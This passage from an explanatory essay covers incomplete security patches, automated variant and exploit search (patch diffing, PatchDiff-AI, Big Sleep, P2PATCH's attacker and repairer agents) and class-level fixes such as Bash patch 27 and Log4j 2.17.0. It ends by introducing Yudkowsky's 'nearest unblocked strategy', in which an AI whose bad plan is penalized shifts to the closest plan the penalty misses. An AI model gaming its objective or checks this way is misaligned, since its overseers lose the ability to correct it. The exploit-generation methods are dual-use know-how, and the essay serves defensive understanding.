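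The standard makes the counters optional, so a manufacturer can sell DDR5 memory without them. Owners can't add them to modules they already have, and *From Fleet to Lab* predicts that some of those modules will stay in use for another decade. The paper proposes putting the defence in the processor's memory controller, where it could protect DDR5 modules without counters.

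## How do attackers and defenders find variants?

Researchers found many of the later Rowhammer patterns by writing programs that tried one after another. People who look for software variants also search systematically, and attackers and defenders use much the same methods. Both compare a program before and after a patch to learn what changed, and look for the same mistake in code the patch did not touch. They differ mainly in access and timing. A vendor can search its own source code before it releases a patch, while an attacker usually has to wait for the patch and work from the compiled program.

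### Comparing the program before and after a patch

Patch diffing means comparing a program before and after a patch to learn what the patch fixed and what it missed. *Patch Wednesday* (Dahan, 2025) describes how a researcher does this with a Windows update. They find the file that probably contained the flaw, compare its old and new versions, and separate the security changes from routine ones. They then work out the root cause, look for a way to trigger it, and judge whether the fix is complete. This can take weeks by hand. Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and attackers start analyzing them so quickly that people in the field call the next day "Exploit Wednesday".

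In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, showed that a computer could do much of this work. Their method relies on the fact that developers often fix a flaw by adding a check, and that the check describes the inputs an attacker needs. The paper illustrates this with a program that does roughly the following:

```
if input is even:   s = input + 2
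otherwise:          s = input + 3
reserve s bytes of memory
```

The program stores these numbers in 32 bits, so the largest value is 4,294,967,295. If the input is 4,294,967,294, adding 2 makes the number wrap round to 0, and the program reserves no memory for data it is about to use. Only three of the roughly 4.3 billion inputs cause this, so someone trying inputs at random would probably need more than a billion attempts. The patch adds a line that stops the program unless `s` is greater than `input`. Anyone who reads that line knows to look for an input that makes `s` smaller than `input`.

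Brumley and colleagues automated the search in four steps:

1. An existing tool compares the two versions and lists the new checks.
2. The system writes a formula that is true of any input that reaches a new check and fails it.
3. A solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a formula, produces such an input.
4. The researchers run the old program on that input to confirm that it does harm.

Writing the formula is the difficult part, because a program can reach the same check by thousands of paths. The researchers tested five Microsoft programs, and following a single recorded run worked for three of them. In the other two, no input that took the recorded path could fail the new check, and a formula covering every path used up the solver's memory. For those two, the researchers followed the recorded run as far as the vulnerable function and then covered every path inside it. They produced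 an exploit for all five programs, each in between 28 seconds and just over six minutes with the fastest method, including the comparison. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that these were not working exploits and that the system automated only one of many steps. This criticism is reasonable for the memory flaws, where the first exploits only crashed the program and taking control required repeated attempts. It is less fair to the exploit for Microsoft's web server, which read files that the server was supposed to hide. The method also depends on the patch adding a check that malicious input would fail, so it would not work if the developers had only enlarged a buffer.

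These exploits work only against computers without the patch. The system could find more exploits for the same flaw by excluding the first answer and running the solver again, but every answer fails the new check, so the patch stops them all. Getting around the patch requires an input that passes the check and still does harm, like the `target_EVIL` path in plexus-utils. A searcher can use the new check to decide where to look, but can't tell from it whether such an input exists.

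Brumley and colleagues were mainly worried about the time it takes to distribute updates. They cited a measurement that 80% of the computers using Windows Update took about a day to check for a new patch, which gives the first recipients plenty of time to attack the rest. One of their suggestions was to send out encrypted patches, then release a short key to everyone at once. That would remove the head start, but attackers could still examine the patch for variants afterwards.

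### Patch diffing with language models

PatchDiff-AI, a system Dahan built at Akamai, uses language models to find the root cause of flaws that Microsoft has patched. One agent narrows down which Windows files are relevant, another takes the files apart and compares them, and a third writes a report. Dahan generated 131 reports on the updates for March to May 2025, for about $0.14 each on average, and checked a selection by hand. The system identified the right file in 88.6% of cases, the right function in 83.9% and the right root cause in 71.4%. When it had the right code, it succeeded about 96% of the time, so most of the failures came from the earlier steps.

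A large or vaguely described update can easily defeat the system. For one flaw in the Windows kernel, where the update had changed 3,791 functions, the system compared two unrelated functions, though it rated its confidence at only 20%. In another update, Microsoft fixed several flaws in the Desktop Window Manager and described them in nearly the same words, and the system attributed three of them to the same code.

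The report on a flaw in Windows' logging system took about two minutes. Dahan and his colleagues then needed a few hours to turn it into an input that crashed the computer, partly because one of the model's suggestions misled them. An experienced researcher still had to supervise, but this work can otherwise take weeks.

Each report ends with an attempt to find a way around the patch. This is the most useful part for anyone looking for variants, but the accuracy figures don't cover it. The system judged the patch for one flaw in Windows' NTFS file system to be complete, but that isn't very reassuring without knowing how often such judgements are right.

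Defenders can also use patch diffing to recognize an attack that has already happened. In February 2026 Microsoft patched CVE-2026-21513, a flaw that let a link in a web page launch a program outside the browser's protections. *Inside the Fix* (Dahan, 2026) describes how PatchDiff-AI located the function that Microsoft had changed. Akamai's researchers then searched public malware collections for files that used this function, and found a shortcut file uploaded on 30 January, before the patch was released. The file, which was linked to APT28, also exploited CVE-2026-21510, the flaw whose February patch Dahan found to be incomplete.

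### Turning a root cause into a pattern

Patch diffing starts from the code that changed, while variant analysis looks for similar vulnerabilities elsewhere, including in code nobody has patched. The searcher states the root cause, turns it into a pattern a tool can search for, scans the code and checks each hit. Stone observes that most researchers find more than one vulnerability at a time.

Choosing the pattern is the step that matters most. The JScript flaws, where the garbage collector failed to track variables that a script could still reach, show why. Someone who had seen only the September 2019 flaw could have described it in at least three ways:

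| What to search for | Which of the five flaws it finds | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A sort that runs a script's function without tracking its list of arguments | September 2019, and one of the two routes from November 2019 | It misses the JSON route and every other kind of variable |
| Any operation that runs a script's function without tracking everything the function can refer to | All except April 2020 | It misses values that belong to the engine, such as temporary text |
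| Any value that the engine uses again after running a script's function | All five | It also reports many values that are safe |

The narrowest pattern describes the observed attack. Microsoft's engineers could have searched for that pattern, found nothing else and concluded that the patch was complete. The middle pattern would have led them to the flaw that attackers used in January 2020, because a script can reach an argument by name as well as through the list. It would still have missed the temporary text in the April flaw, because the script's function had no name for that text.

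The broadest pattern finds all five but also reports a lot of harmless code. A match might be harmless because the value is a plain number, which the garbage collector never reclaims, or because another variable keeps its memory in use. Someone has to check each case. If an engine contained 400 such places and 5 were dangerous, the engineers would have to dismiss 79 false alarms for every real flaw. A searcher can start with a narrow pattern and widen it until the matches are no longer worth the time to check, but the search will miss any flaw that only a broader pattern would match.

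CodeQL, a tool owned by GitHub, is a common way to run such searches. It converts a program's source code into a database, and the searcher writes queries about how its parts relate. For a flaw like the one in plexus-utils, the searcher would specify a source that an attacker controls, such as an entry name in an archive, and a dangerous destination, such as the instruction that writes a file. CodeQL then reports any path data can take from the source to the destination without passing a suitable check.

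The searcher has to define which checks count as suitable. A query that accepted any comparison with the target directory would report the original plexus-utils code but miss the faulty 2016 patch. To find the flaw in the patch, the searcher would need a query for comparisons that lack the separator. The searcher could then run that query on thousands of other projects with little extra work.

Fuzzing doesn't need a description of the faulty code, and it works on programs whose source is secret. But a fuzzer finds only what its inputs are likely to trigger. Stone recommends asking why an existing fuzzer missed a flaw and then modifying the fuzzer. A fuzzer for JScript might generate many scripts that sort a list, but very few in which the sorting function deletes its references and sets off the garbage collector. If engineers changed the fuzzer to do this inside every callback, it would test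 the conditions behind all these flaws, even in operations that nobody had thought to list.

### Scanning the Linux kernel's past fixes

Liu and colleagues, who studied incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel, also tried to find new ones by searching for patterns in old patches. They collected the patches for 1,615 vulnerabilities and split them into 2,753 pieces, one per changed file. A tool called FixMiner described each change by its structure, ignoring details such as variable names, and sorted the changes into 311 patterns. When a patch made the same change in many similar files, the researchers looked by hand for a related file that the patch had missed.

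One of the two cases they found involved a 2017 fix for how the kernel places memory near a program's stack. The old code only checked that new memory would end before the next area began. The fix also required a gap between them, so that a growing stack would not run into other data. Developers made this change for 12 types of processor, but the code for another type, NDS32, still had the old check.

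Linux did not support NDS32 until 2018, the year after the fix, so Liu and colleagues are unfair to the people who wrote the fix when they call it incomplete. The developers who added NDS32 support had reused existing code without the correction. Even a patch that covers every existing copy of a flaw can't cover copies made later, so a search for variants has to be repeated as the program changes.

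The other case was in drivers for satellite television equipment. A message could hold 6 bytes, but some drivers accepted lengths of up to 15. A 2015 vulnerability entry covers the fix, which compares the length with the buffer's actual size. At least five related drivers had no length check, so a search for the number 15 would have missed them. Liu and colleagues found them by examining the whole driver family. The maintainers had already fixed these drivers without recording a vulnerability, so only the NDS32 flaw was still open.

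The method looks only for fixes that developers repeated in some places and omitted in others, so its two finds from 1,615 vulnerabilities don't measure how many incomplete fixes remain. It would miss a check in the wrong place, as in FreeType, or one with the wrong boundary.

### Big Sleep

Big Sleep, a project of Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind, gives a language model the tools of a security researcher. For its first variant search, in 2024, the team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related unfixed problems. This is easier than searching a large program for any flaw, because the earlier change provides an example of what to look for.

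The agent found a flaw in how SQLite handled −1, which it used as a special marker for a column. One function treated the marker as an ordinary position and could write just before the start of a buffer. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. The existing fuzzers had not found it, and the team failed to rediscover it with another 150 processor-hours of fuzzing.

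Google has since used Big Sleep to look for flaws more generally. In July 2025 it announced that the agent had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which attackers already knew about and were apparently preparing to use. In August 2025 it announced 20 more flaws, mostly in open-source software. These are Google's own accounts of its successes, and they leave out how often the agent raised false alarms and how many variants it missed. Big Sleep works on readable source code, as Dahan notes, so his own system needed a different approach for Windows.

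### Setting one AI agent against another

A developer could search for variants while writing the patch rather than after its release. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested this with P2PATCH, a system they built around examples like plexus-utils, in which one AI agent attacks a program and another repairs it. Their test set contained 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++, from 61 open-source projects.

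Both agents receive a description of the weakness and the places in the code where it seems to occur. They don't get the catalogue number, the official patch or access to the web. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. The attacking agent writes an attack on the original program, with up to three attempts to make it work.
2. The repairing agent changes the program until that attack fails.
3. The attacking agent studies the repaired program and looks for a different attack on the same weakness.
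4. If it succeeds, the repairing agent has to block the new attack as well, and the attacking agent tries again. There are at most four such rounds.

A separate program decides whether the attacking and repairing agents have succeeded. It runs each attack and records a success, a failure or an unclear result, so a broken test doesn't count as a successful repair. It also restores any file an agent wasn't supposed to change, because otherwise the attacker could add a weakness and the repairer could pass by deleting the attacks. At the end, the system replays every earlier attack and tests whether the patched software still works normally, and two people review the patch.

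In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent found a confirmed bypass after the repair had blocked its first attack. It found no bypasses in 60 runs, one in 26, two in 7, three in 4 and four in 4. The limit was four, so there may have been more to find in the last 4 runs. These counts also give the success rate in each round, because only runs with a bypass continued to the next. Two runs never produced a working first attack, so 99 entered the first round.

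| Round | Runs that entered | Runs in which the attacker found a new bypass | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The data can't show that repairs never get better, even though the attacker does as well in the fourth round as in the first. The last group has only 8 runs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Runs in which the first repair held also drop out, which leaves the later rounds with the vulnerabilities that the repairing agent handles worst. The rate could therefore stay flat even if each patch were better than the one before it.

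Iranmanesh and colleagues describe 41% as an upper limit on the share of runs with a truly different bypass. The system rejects exact repeats of earlier attacks but doesn't check for the same attack in a different encoding. The figure covers patches by one AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and isn't comparable with Li and Paxson's estimate that 7% of human developers' fixes were incomplete. With three other models, each both attacking and patching, the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%. A low share could mean that a model patches well or attacks badly.

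### Did the extra attacks improve the patches?

A patch that blocks every attack the agent found might still fail against others. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore wrote 390 attacks by hand and hid them from the agents until the repairs were finished. The official patches blocked 324 of these, so the other 66 tested whether the agents could do better than the original developers.

| Attacks kept from the agents | Blocked after a single repair | Blocked by P2PATCH |
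|---|---|---|
| Those the official patch stops (101 vulnerabilities) | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Those the official patch leaves open (40 vulnerabilities) | 42.1% | 62.5% |

These are averages across vulnerabilities, and a run that produced no acceptable patch counts as zero. The gain on the first group is modest. P2PATCH did better on 17 vulnerabilities and worse on 3, and the two methods tied on the other 81. P2PATCH also cost more, at $2.09 per vulnerability versus $0.45 for a single repair.

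Most of the improvement came from attacking the repaired program. Showing the repairing agent a working attack before it started raised the two scores by 2.7 and 5 percentage points, increases that could be due to chance. The rounds of further attacks added 3.8 and 15.4 points and never lowered the score for any vulnerability. Nearly all of this gain came in the first two or three rounds.

Seeing a working attack first can make a patch worse. For a flaw in the Java library Hutool, a patch written in one attempt, without an example attack, blocked 80% of the hidden attacks that the official patch stops. When the agent saw an attack first, it fixed only the route that attack used, and its patch blocked 20%. Stone criticizes human developers for fixing flaws this narrowly. The attacking agent found no bypass, so the system accepted the narrower patch.

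Other repair systems have the same weakness when they test a patch only against the original attack. One of them, LoopRepair, produced patches that passed its own test for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. Of the 39 vulnerabilities for which the researchers could measure protection against hidden attacks, only 10 received a patch that blocked all the hidden attacks the official fix stops.

The researchers also found attacks that got past 40 of the 101 official patches. The vulnerabilities were not a random sample, and some of these attacks may be impossible in a real product, so the result does not show how often patches fail in general. Of the 23 gaps whose history the team examined in more detail, developers had later closed 14, typically about two years after the official patch, and 9 were still open in August 2026. Li and Paxson could count a patch as incomplete only if someone had already corrected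 it, so they would have missed those 9.

All of these vulnerabilities were public, so the models may have learned about some of them in training. This could raise every method's score, but it is less likely to explain the difference between two methods that used the same model.

### Does cheaper search help attackers or defenders?

Attackers and defenders can now both search with much less effort. *Why AI-Powered Vulnerability Discovery Strengthens Akamai's Security Mission* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders found these flaws, but an attacker with a similar model could presumably find many of them too.

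Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, the company's system for finding flaws, in which some agents look for suspicious code and others try to refute their findings. Findings that the second group can't refute become more credible. This approach could make it more practical to search for variants with broad patterns, whose main drawback is the time experts spend on false alarms. If models can dismiss most false alarms with little effort, both defenders and attackers could use patterns that were once too broad to be useful.

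Defenders are finding more vulnerabilities. In *Patch Tuesday Can't Keep Pace with AI*, Bermingham (2026) reports that Microsoft's July 2026 release covered more than 600 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record, set in June. Microsoft (2026) had warned customers in May that faster discovery would make the monthly updates larger. Once a computer is updated, attackers can no longer use the flaws that Microsoft has removed.

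But each patch also shows attackers where to look. PatchDiff-AI's reports cost $0.14 each on average, so covering a release of 600 patches would cost about $84. Many of the reports would be wrong, and none would be a finished exploit, but an attacker needs only a few good ones. If 5% of the patches were incomplete, the release would leave 30 flaws whose locations were now public.

A vendor could look for those 30 before the release. At P2PATCH's price, attacking and repairing 600 patches would cost roughly $1,250, which is trivial for Microsoft. The real cost would be higher, because Windows is harder to build and test than the projects in the experiment, and engineers would have to review the results. But the vendor has the source code and can search before anyone else sees the patch, so cheap search helps defenders most at this stage. If the vendor skips it, attackers can still run the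 same search after the release.

After the release, attackers have the advantage until customers install the update. Automation has done much less to shorten that delay, because administrators still have to test updates and restart machines, and testing takes longer when there are 600 fixes instead of 60. Microsoft now tells customers that detecting and containing an attack quickly matters as much as patching quickly. Bermingham, who works for a company that sells software for managing updates, cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which exploited vulnerabilities were the most common cause for the first time in 19 years. That ranking suggests that defenders' faster searching has not yet been enough to protect customers, though it doesn't show how many of the breaches involved variants or AI.

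Attackers gain most where nobody maintains the software. Iranmanesh and colleagues reported the nine open gaps to the eight projects responsible, but two of the projects' repositories had been inactive for more than two years. An attacker can search that code as easily as any other, but there may be nobody left to patch it.

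## Which fixes have ended a whole class of attacks?

Even developers who find every variant of a flaw have to search again whenever the program changes. A class-level fix removes that need by making a whole kind of vulnerability impossible or unexploitable. Such a fix is easiest to judge when developers first tried narrow repairs on the same flaw, as they did with Shellshock in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021.

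### Shellshock

Bash is a program that reads and runs commands on many Linux and Mac computers. When one program starts another, it passes on a set of environment variables, each with a name and a text value. In 1989 Brian Fox, Bash's lead developer at the time, used these variables to pass functions (short named scripts) from one copy of Bash to the next. If any variable's value began with the characters `() {`, Bash treated that value as a function definition.

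Web servers later began to put parts of each visitor's request into environment variables. For example, a visitor's cookies go into a variable called `HTTP_COOKIE`, and the visitor controls what they contain. If the server then started Bash, Bash would accept a cookie written in the right form as a function and run any commands that followed the definition. Stéphane Chazelas discovered this flaw in September 2014. In *Shellshock*, Wheeler (2014) reconstructs the next three weeks from dated mailing-list posts and patches.

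| Date in 2014 | Official patch for Bash 4.3 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | 25 | Made Bash stop at the end of the function definition |
| 26 September | 26 | Repaired an error in Bash's parser |
| 27 September | 27 | Made Bash accept functions only from variables with special names |
| 1 October | 28 | Repaired two more parser errors |
| 2 October | 29 | Repaired another parser error |
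| 5 October | 30 | Repaired another parser error |

Patch 25 stopped the original attack, but Bash still sent outsiders' text to its parser, which works out the structure of a command and was not designed to handle hostile input. About seven hours after the patch came out, Tavis Ormandy of Google published a parser error that got around it. Zalewski (2014), in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)*, describes running a fuzzer for a couple of hours on a single processor core, starting from one harmless function definition. The fuzzer found two new serious flaws and rediscovered three of the four that others had already reported.

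Patch 27 instead gave functions their own kind of variable name, as Weimer (2014) of Red Hat had proposed on 25 September. In the official version, a function called `backup` is stored in a variable called `BASH_FUNC_backup%%`, and Bash ignores function definitions in all other variables. A visitor to a website can put anything in `HTTP_COOKIE` but can't rename it, so Bash won't treat its contents as a function. One aim of the patch, according to its description (Bash, 2014), was to avoid "depending only on an environment variable's contents" when deciding what is a function.

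Wheeler suggested leaving out the ending of the name, in case older systems could not handle unusual characters. Blake (2014), in *Issues with exported functions*, replied that with only a prefix, an ordinary variable could have the same name. The official ending contains percent signs, which aren't allowed in shell variable names, so it rules out a clash.

This change left the parser's errors in place but kept ordinary outside input from reaching them. Ormandy pointed out that the errors would then stop being security issues, and Ramey (2014), Bash's maintainer, agreed to the change in *CVE-2014-6271*. Patches 28 to 30 therefore fixed ordinary bugs. Shellshock received six CVE numbers in all, and Zalewski (2014), in *more bash parser bugs (CVE-2014-6277, CVE-2014-6278)*, confirms that Weimer's change protects against all six.

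Patch 27 still depends on outsiders being unable to choose variable names. Wheeler argues that this is safe to assume, because anyone who can set any variable can take over the program anyway, for example by changing `PATH`, which determines where the computer looks for programs. FreeBSD and NetBSD were more cautious and made Bash ignore all passed functions unless the user asks for them. Blake and Wheeler would have preferred both measures. The developers of ksh, another shell, had avoided the problem by deciding not to let it import functions.

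The broader fix, patch 27, also restricted function names. This broke programs that followed Google's advice to use two colons in those names. Vendors who prefer narrow patches worry about this kind of breakage.

The first widely used test for Shellshock ran the original exploit, so computers with only patch 25 passed. Zalewski's replacement test checked whether Bash would accept any function from an ordinary variable. It identified computers with only patch 25 as vulnerable without needing an example of each parser error.

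### Log4Shell

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record events in a log. Administrators can write placeholders, called lookups, which Log4j replaces with other text. One kind of lookup uses JNDI, a Java feature that finds data and program objects by name, sometimes on another computer.

Log4j also expanded placeholders in the messages it recorded. If a website logged the usernames from failed logins, an attacker could enter a placeholder pointing to their own server as the username. Log4j would then fetch code from that server and run it. As with Shellshock, the program treated an outsider's text as an instruction.

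The developers needed four releases to deal with the flaw and its relatives, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*.

| Version | Main change | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | Turned message lookups off by default and restricted JNDI to the same computer by default | Run code on systems with certain settings |
| 2.16.0 | Removed message lookups and turned JNDI off by default | Crash the program on systems with certain settings |
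| 2.17.0 | Stopped expanding placeholders inside inserted values and removed JNDI's access to remote directories | Run code, but only with permission to change the configuration |
| 2.17.1 | Restricted JNDI in database settings too | None of the above |

Version 2.15.0 failed because outside text could still reach the placeholder code through Log4j's configuration. An administrator might put `${ctx:loginId}` there to include the user's login name in every line of the log. Log4j would insert the name and then look for more placeholders inside it. Turning off message lookups did not stop this, because the name did not come through the message. Researchers also found ways around the restriction on JNDI, which should have limited the harm.

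People took several days to realize how serious the remaining flaw was. On 14 December, The Register (2021) reported that Log4j 2.15.0 had closed the original hole and called the remaining flaw a "moderate-severity oversight". Three days later, Apache raised the flaw's severity score from 3.7 to 9.0 out of 10, according to TechTarget's *Log4j gets a second update as security woes pile up*.

Log4j 2.16.0 removed the feature that the original attack had used. According to the release note, which the networking project ONAP reproduces, leaving JNDI on by default created "an undue risk for our users". But Log4j still expanded placeholders inside the login name, so an attacker could supply a placeholder that referred to itself, which Log4j would keep expanding until the program crashed.

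I would call 2.17.0 the structural fix, because from then on Log4j expanded nested placeholders only in text from the configuration. The Apache Software Foundation seems to have come to a similar view. It first listed the original flaw as fixed in 2.15.0, but its revised advisory gives 2.17.0 as the first fixed version on the main release line. Version 2.17.1 matters less, because the flaw it fixed requires an attacker who can rewrite the configuration and so already has considerable access to the system.

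Apache also had to withdraw some of its advice to people who could not upgrade. It had suggested a setting that turned off message lookups, then found that programs could still trigger them through other functions. Deleting the JNDI lookup code from Log4j worked better because every version of the remote attack had to use that code. Attackers could still use other placeholders to crash the program or expose private data in the log.

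### Separating data from instructions

Wheeler thinks many security problems come from mixing data with code. He points to Apache Struts, a system for building websites, which treated the names and values in submitted web forms as expressions it could run. Its developers responded by blocking specific attacks one at a time.

The best-known fix of this kind is for SQL injection, an attack on programs that query a database. Suppose an online shop looks up orders like this:

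```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'
```

If the program pastes the customer's name between the quotation marks, a visitor can type a name containing a quotation mark, which ends the name early and makes the database treat the rest as part of the command. The visitor could add a condition that is always true and receive everyone's orders. Banning quotation marks would reject names like O'Brien, and it wouldn't protect a search by order number, where the attacker doesn't need a quotation mark.

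A parameterized query, also known as a prepared statement, contains a marker where the name will go:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command first and receives the name separately. It then treats the name only as a value to look for, whatever characters it contains, so the developer doesn't need to know what attacks look like.

Wheeler adds that this works only when developers use it correctly. The marker can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so a developer who lets visitors choose which column to sort by may paste their choice into the command and bring the flaw back. To avoid this, the developer needs to check the choice against a list of permitted columns.

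Parameterized queries haven't ended SQL injection. Charrier and colleagues found that SQL and command injection were common among the 2025 zero-days in web-facing business equipment, and CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists an SQL injection flaw in FortiWeb, a product meant to protect websites from attack. Unlike Bash's patch 27, which protected everyone who installed it, parameterized queries protect only the commands in which a developer has used them. Their overall effect is hard to measure because nobody counts the attacks that fail on safely written queries.

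A programming language or a browser can make the safe method harder to avoid. Early versions of PHP, a language for building websites, automatically turned anything a visitor sent into variables in the program, so an attacker could set variables that the programmer had forgotten to set. Version 4.2.0 stopped this by default, and programs had to read outside data explicitly. Similarly, a standard called Content Security Policy lets a website give the browser a list of places it may load scripts from. The browser then won't run a script that an attacker has inserted into the page. Website owners usually have to move their own scripts into separate files first, which is a lot of work on an old site.

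### Memory-safe languages

Many of the flaws that attackers have exploited through variants, including those in FreeType, JScript and WebKit, are memory-safety flaws, in which a program writes past the end of a buffer or uses memory it has already released. C and C++ programmers have to prevent such mistakes themselves. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of them automatically, partly by rejecting unsafe code before it runs and partly by checking each access as it happens.

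FreeType's 2014 and 2020 flaws involved different errors in calculating the size of a picture, but both made the program write past the end of a buffer. Ordinary Rust code would have checked each position before writing and stopped the program if that position was outside the buffer. An attacker could still have caused a crash, but could not have overwritten the neighbouring memory. The check would have worked for both flaws because it doesn't depend on how the program got the wrong size.

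The best measurements come from Android. Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, and in November 2025 that they had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022.

Google reduced memory-safety flaws mainly by using memory-safe languages for new code, without rewriting most of the old code. This worked because most memory-safety flaws were in new or recently changed code. Old code gradually becomes safer as engineers find and fix its flaws, as long as nobody adds more.

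Google also estimated that Android's Rust code had about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for its C and C++ code. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because researchers have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw found in about five million lines. But even if researchers had missed 99 flaws for every one they found, the Rust code would still have a fiftieth as many flaws per line.

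Rust also lets programmers turn off some of its checks in marked sections, which they sometimes need to do when working directly with hardware. A mistake there can reintroduce memory-safety flaws, although reviewers know where to look. Memory safety would not have prevented Log4Shell, because Log4j is written in Java, which is already memory-safe.

### Proving that a program matches its specification

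Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs that somebody tries, a proof can cover every possible input.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers wrote an abstract description of what the kernel may do, and in 2009 they completed their main proof, which shows that the C code can do only what the description allows. A computer checked each step. The proof rules out buffer overflows and the use of released memory, among other errors. Later proofs showed that the kernel also keeps programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission.

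The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that a small amount of hand-written machine-level code was right, and that the hardware worked as described. Researchers later removed the compiler assumption by checking the finished machine code, but they still had to trust the hardware, so the proof gave no protection against Meltdown. It also didn't cover timing leaks. The hardware contracts that researchers proposed after Spectre would supply part of the missing hardware description.

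CompCert is a C compiler whose developers, led by Xavier Leroy, proved that its output behaves as the original program specifies. The proof doesn't apply to a program that breaks the rules of C, for example by reading past the end of an array, because the C standard doesn't define what such a program should do.

Researchers at the University of Utah published an independent test of CompCert in 2011. They used a program called Csmith to generate random C programs, and looked for compilers that translated them incorrectly. They reported more than 325 bugs in various compilers, including some in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations by the parts that had been proved correct.

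One of CompCert's problems came from its specification of PowerPC processors, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. As a result, CompCert produced an instruction with a number that did not fit in 16 bits, and the next tool in the process rejected it. The proof was valid, but it relied on a description that differed slightly from the real processor.

Formal verification also takes a lot of work. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on the proof for roughly 8,700 lines of C. Wheeler counts about 115,700 lines in Bash 4.3, which would take more than 260 person-years at the same rate. The real figure could be higher, because Bash's developers did not write it with a proof in mind. It makes more sense to verify a small component that the rest of the system depends on.

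### What the successful fixes share

These fixes have a similar structure, although they work at very different levels.

| Fix | What it allows | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Bash patch 27 | Functions from variables with special names | At the point where Bash reads its variables |
| Log4j 2.17.0 | Nested placeholders in text from the configuration | Wherever Log4j expands placeholders |
| Parameterized queries | Outside text as a value | In the database, after it has worked out the command |
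| Memory-safe languages | Access to memory that is in use and within bounds | At every access, outside the marked sections |
| seL4's proof | Behaviour that the specification permits | Across the kernel's C code |

In each case the developers defined what the program may do instead of listing attacks to block. They enforced this rule at a point every attack has to pass through, so they did not need to find every path leading there. The rule also did not depend on the form of the attack. The standard's defense against Rowhammer, which counts every activation of every memory row, has the same features.

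Shellshock is unusually good evidence that this approach works against attacks the developer has not seen. Zalewski found two flaws that patches 25 and 26 did not stop. Weimer's patch stopped both, and he had posted it six days before Zalewski published the details.

Defining what is allowed is not enough, as the 2016 check in plexus-utils and the JNDI restriction in Log4j 2.15.0 showed. The rule must also match the actual security boundary, and the program must enforce it on the same data it later uses, which FreeType failed to do.

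I have also chosen these examples because they worked, so they can't show how often a fix with these features succeeds.

### Where attackers go next

When one kind of attack becomes difficult, attackers can switch to another. Defenders detected 15 browser zero-days in 2022, down from 26 the year before. Google attributes the drop partly to new browser defences and partly to the growing use of attacks that need no click, which usually target other software. By 2025 browsers accounted for less than 10% of detected zero-days, while operating systems' share had risen from 33% to 44% in two years.

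Charrier and colleagues read the fall in browser attacks as a sign that the defences are working, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding, which may explain part of the fall. The rise in operating-system zero-days, from 31 in 2024 to 39 in 2025, needs similar caution. Phones account for six of the eight extra flaws. Some phone attacks now combine three or more flaws to get past newer defences, and researchers are recovering more of these combinations in full, both of which raise the count.

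The way attackers escaped from browsers in 2025 is more direct evidence of displacement. A browser runs each web page in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain an attack. The escapes that Charrier and colleagues examined used flaws in the operating system or in the software for particular graphics chips, and none relied on a general flaw in the sandbox itself. In one case, an attacker who had taken over a page's process in Chrome could send Android a malicious notification and gain control of a more powerful part of the system.

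A fix can still help when attackers move to other flaws. An attacker who needs three flaws instead of one has to find all three, and loses the attack when a vendor fixes any of them. But a company could see little benefit from strengthening its browser if attackers can get in through a badly written firewall. About 35% of the 2025 zero-days were memory-safety flaws, according to Charrier and colleagues, so even perfect memory safety would have left about two-thirds of them.

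A class-level fix also does not protect people who keep running the old code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025) reports an analysis by the security company Sonatype, which found that 13% of that year's 300 million Log4j downloads were vulnerable to Log4Shell, even though a safe version had been available for four years. Automated systems may download the same version many times, so the 13% is not the share of computers at risk.

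Old versions of Bash have stayed in use even longer. On 2 October 2025, CISA added CVE-2014-6278, one of the two flaws Zalewski's fuzzer had found, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities (GCVE, 2026). Patch 27 had made that flaw unexploitable in ordinary use eleven years earlier, so the attackers had presumably found systems without the patch.

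## Does the lesson carry over to patching an AI's objective?

Bash's developers ended Shellshock when they stopped fixing parser errors one at a time and changed which variables could hold a function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, argues that people who correct an AI system face a similar choice. If they forbid bad plans one by one, he expects the system to keep choosing other bad plans. His argument is about a system that picks whichever plan scores highest on a fixed objective, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems work like that.

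### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky describes the problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. An AI system picks a bad plan, and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude it. The system then picks again, with the rest of its objective unchanged. Plans that resemble the bad one probably score well for the same reasons, so the new choice may be the most similar plan the penalty doesn't cover.

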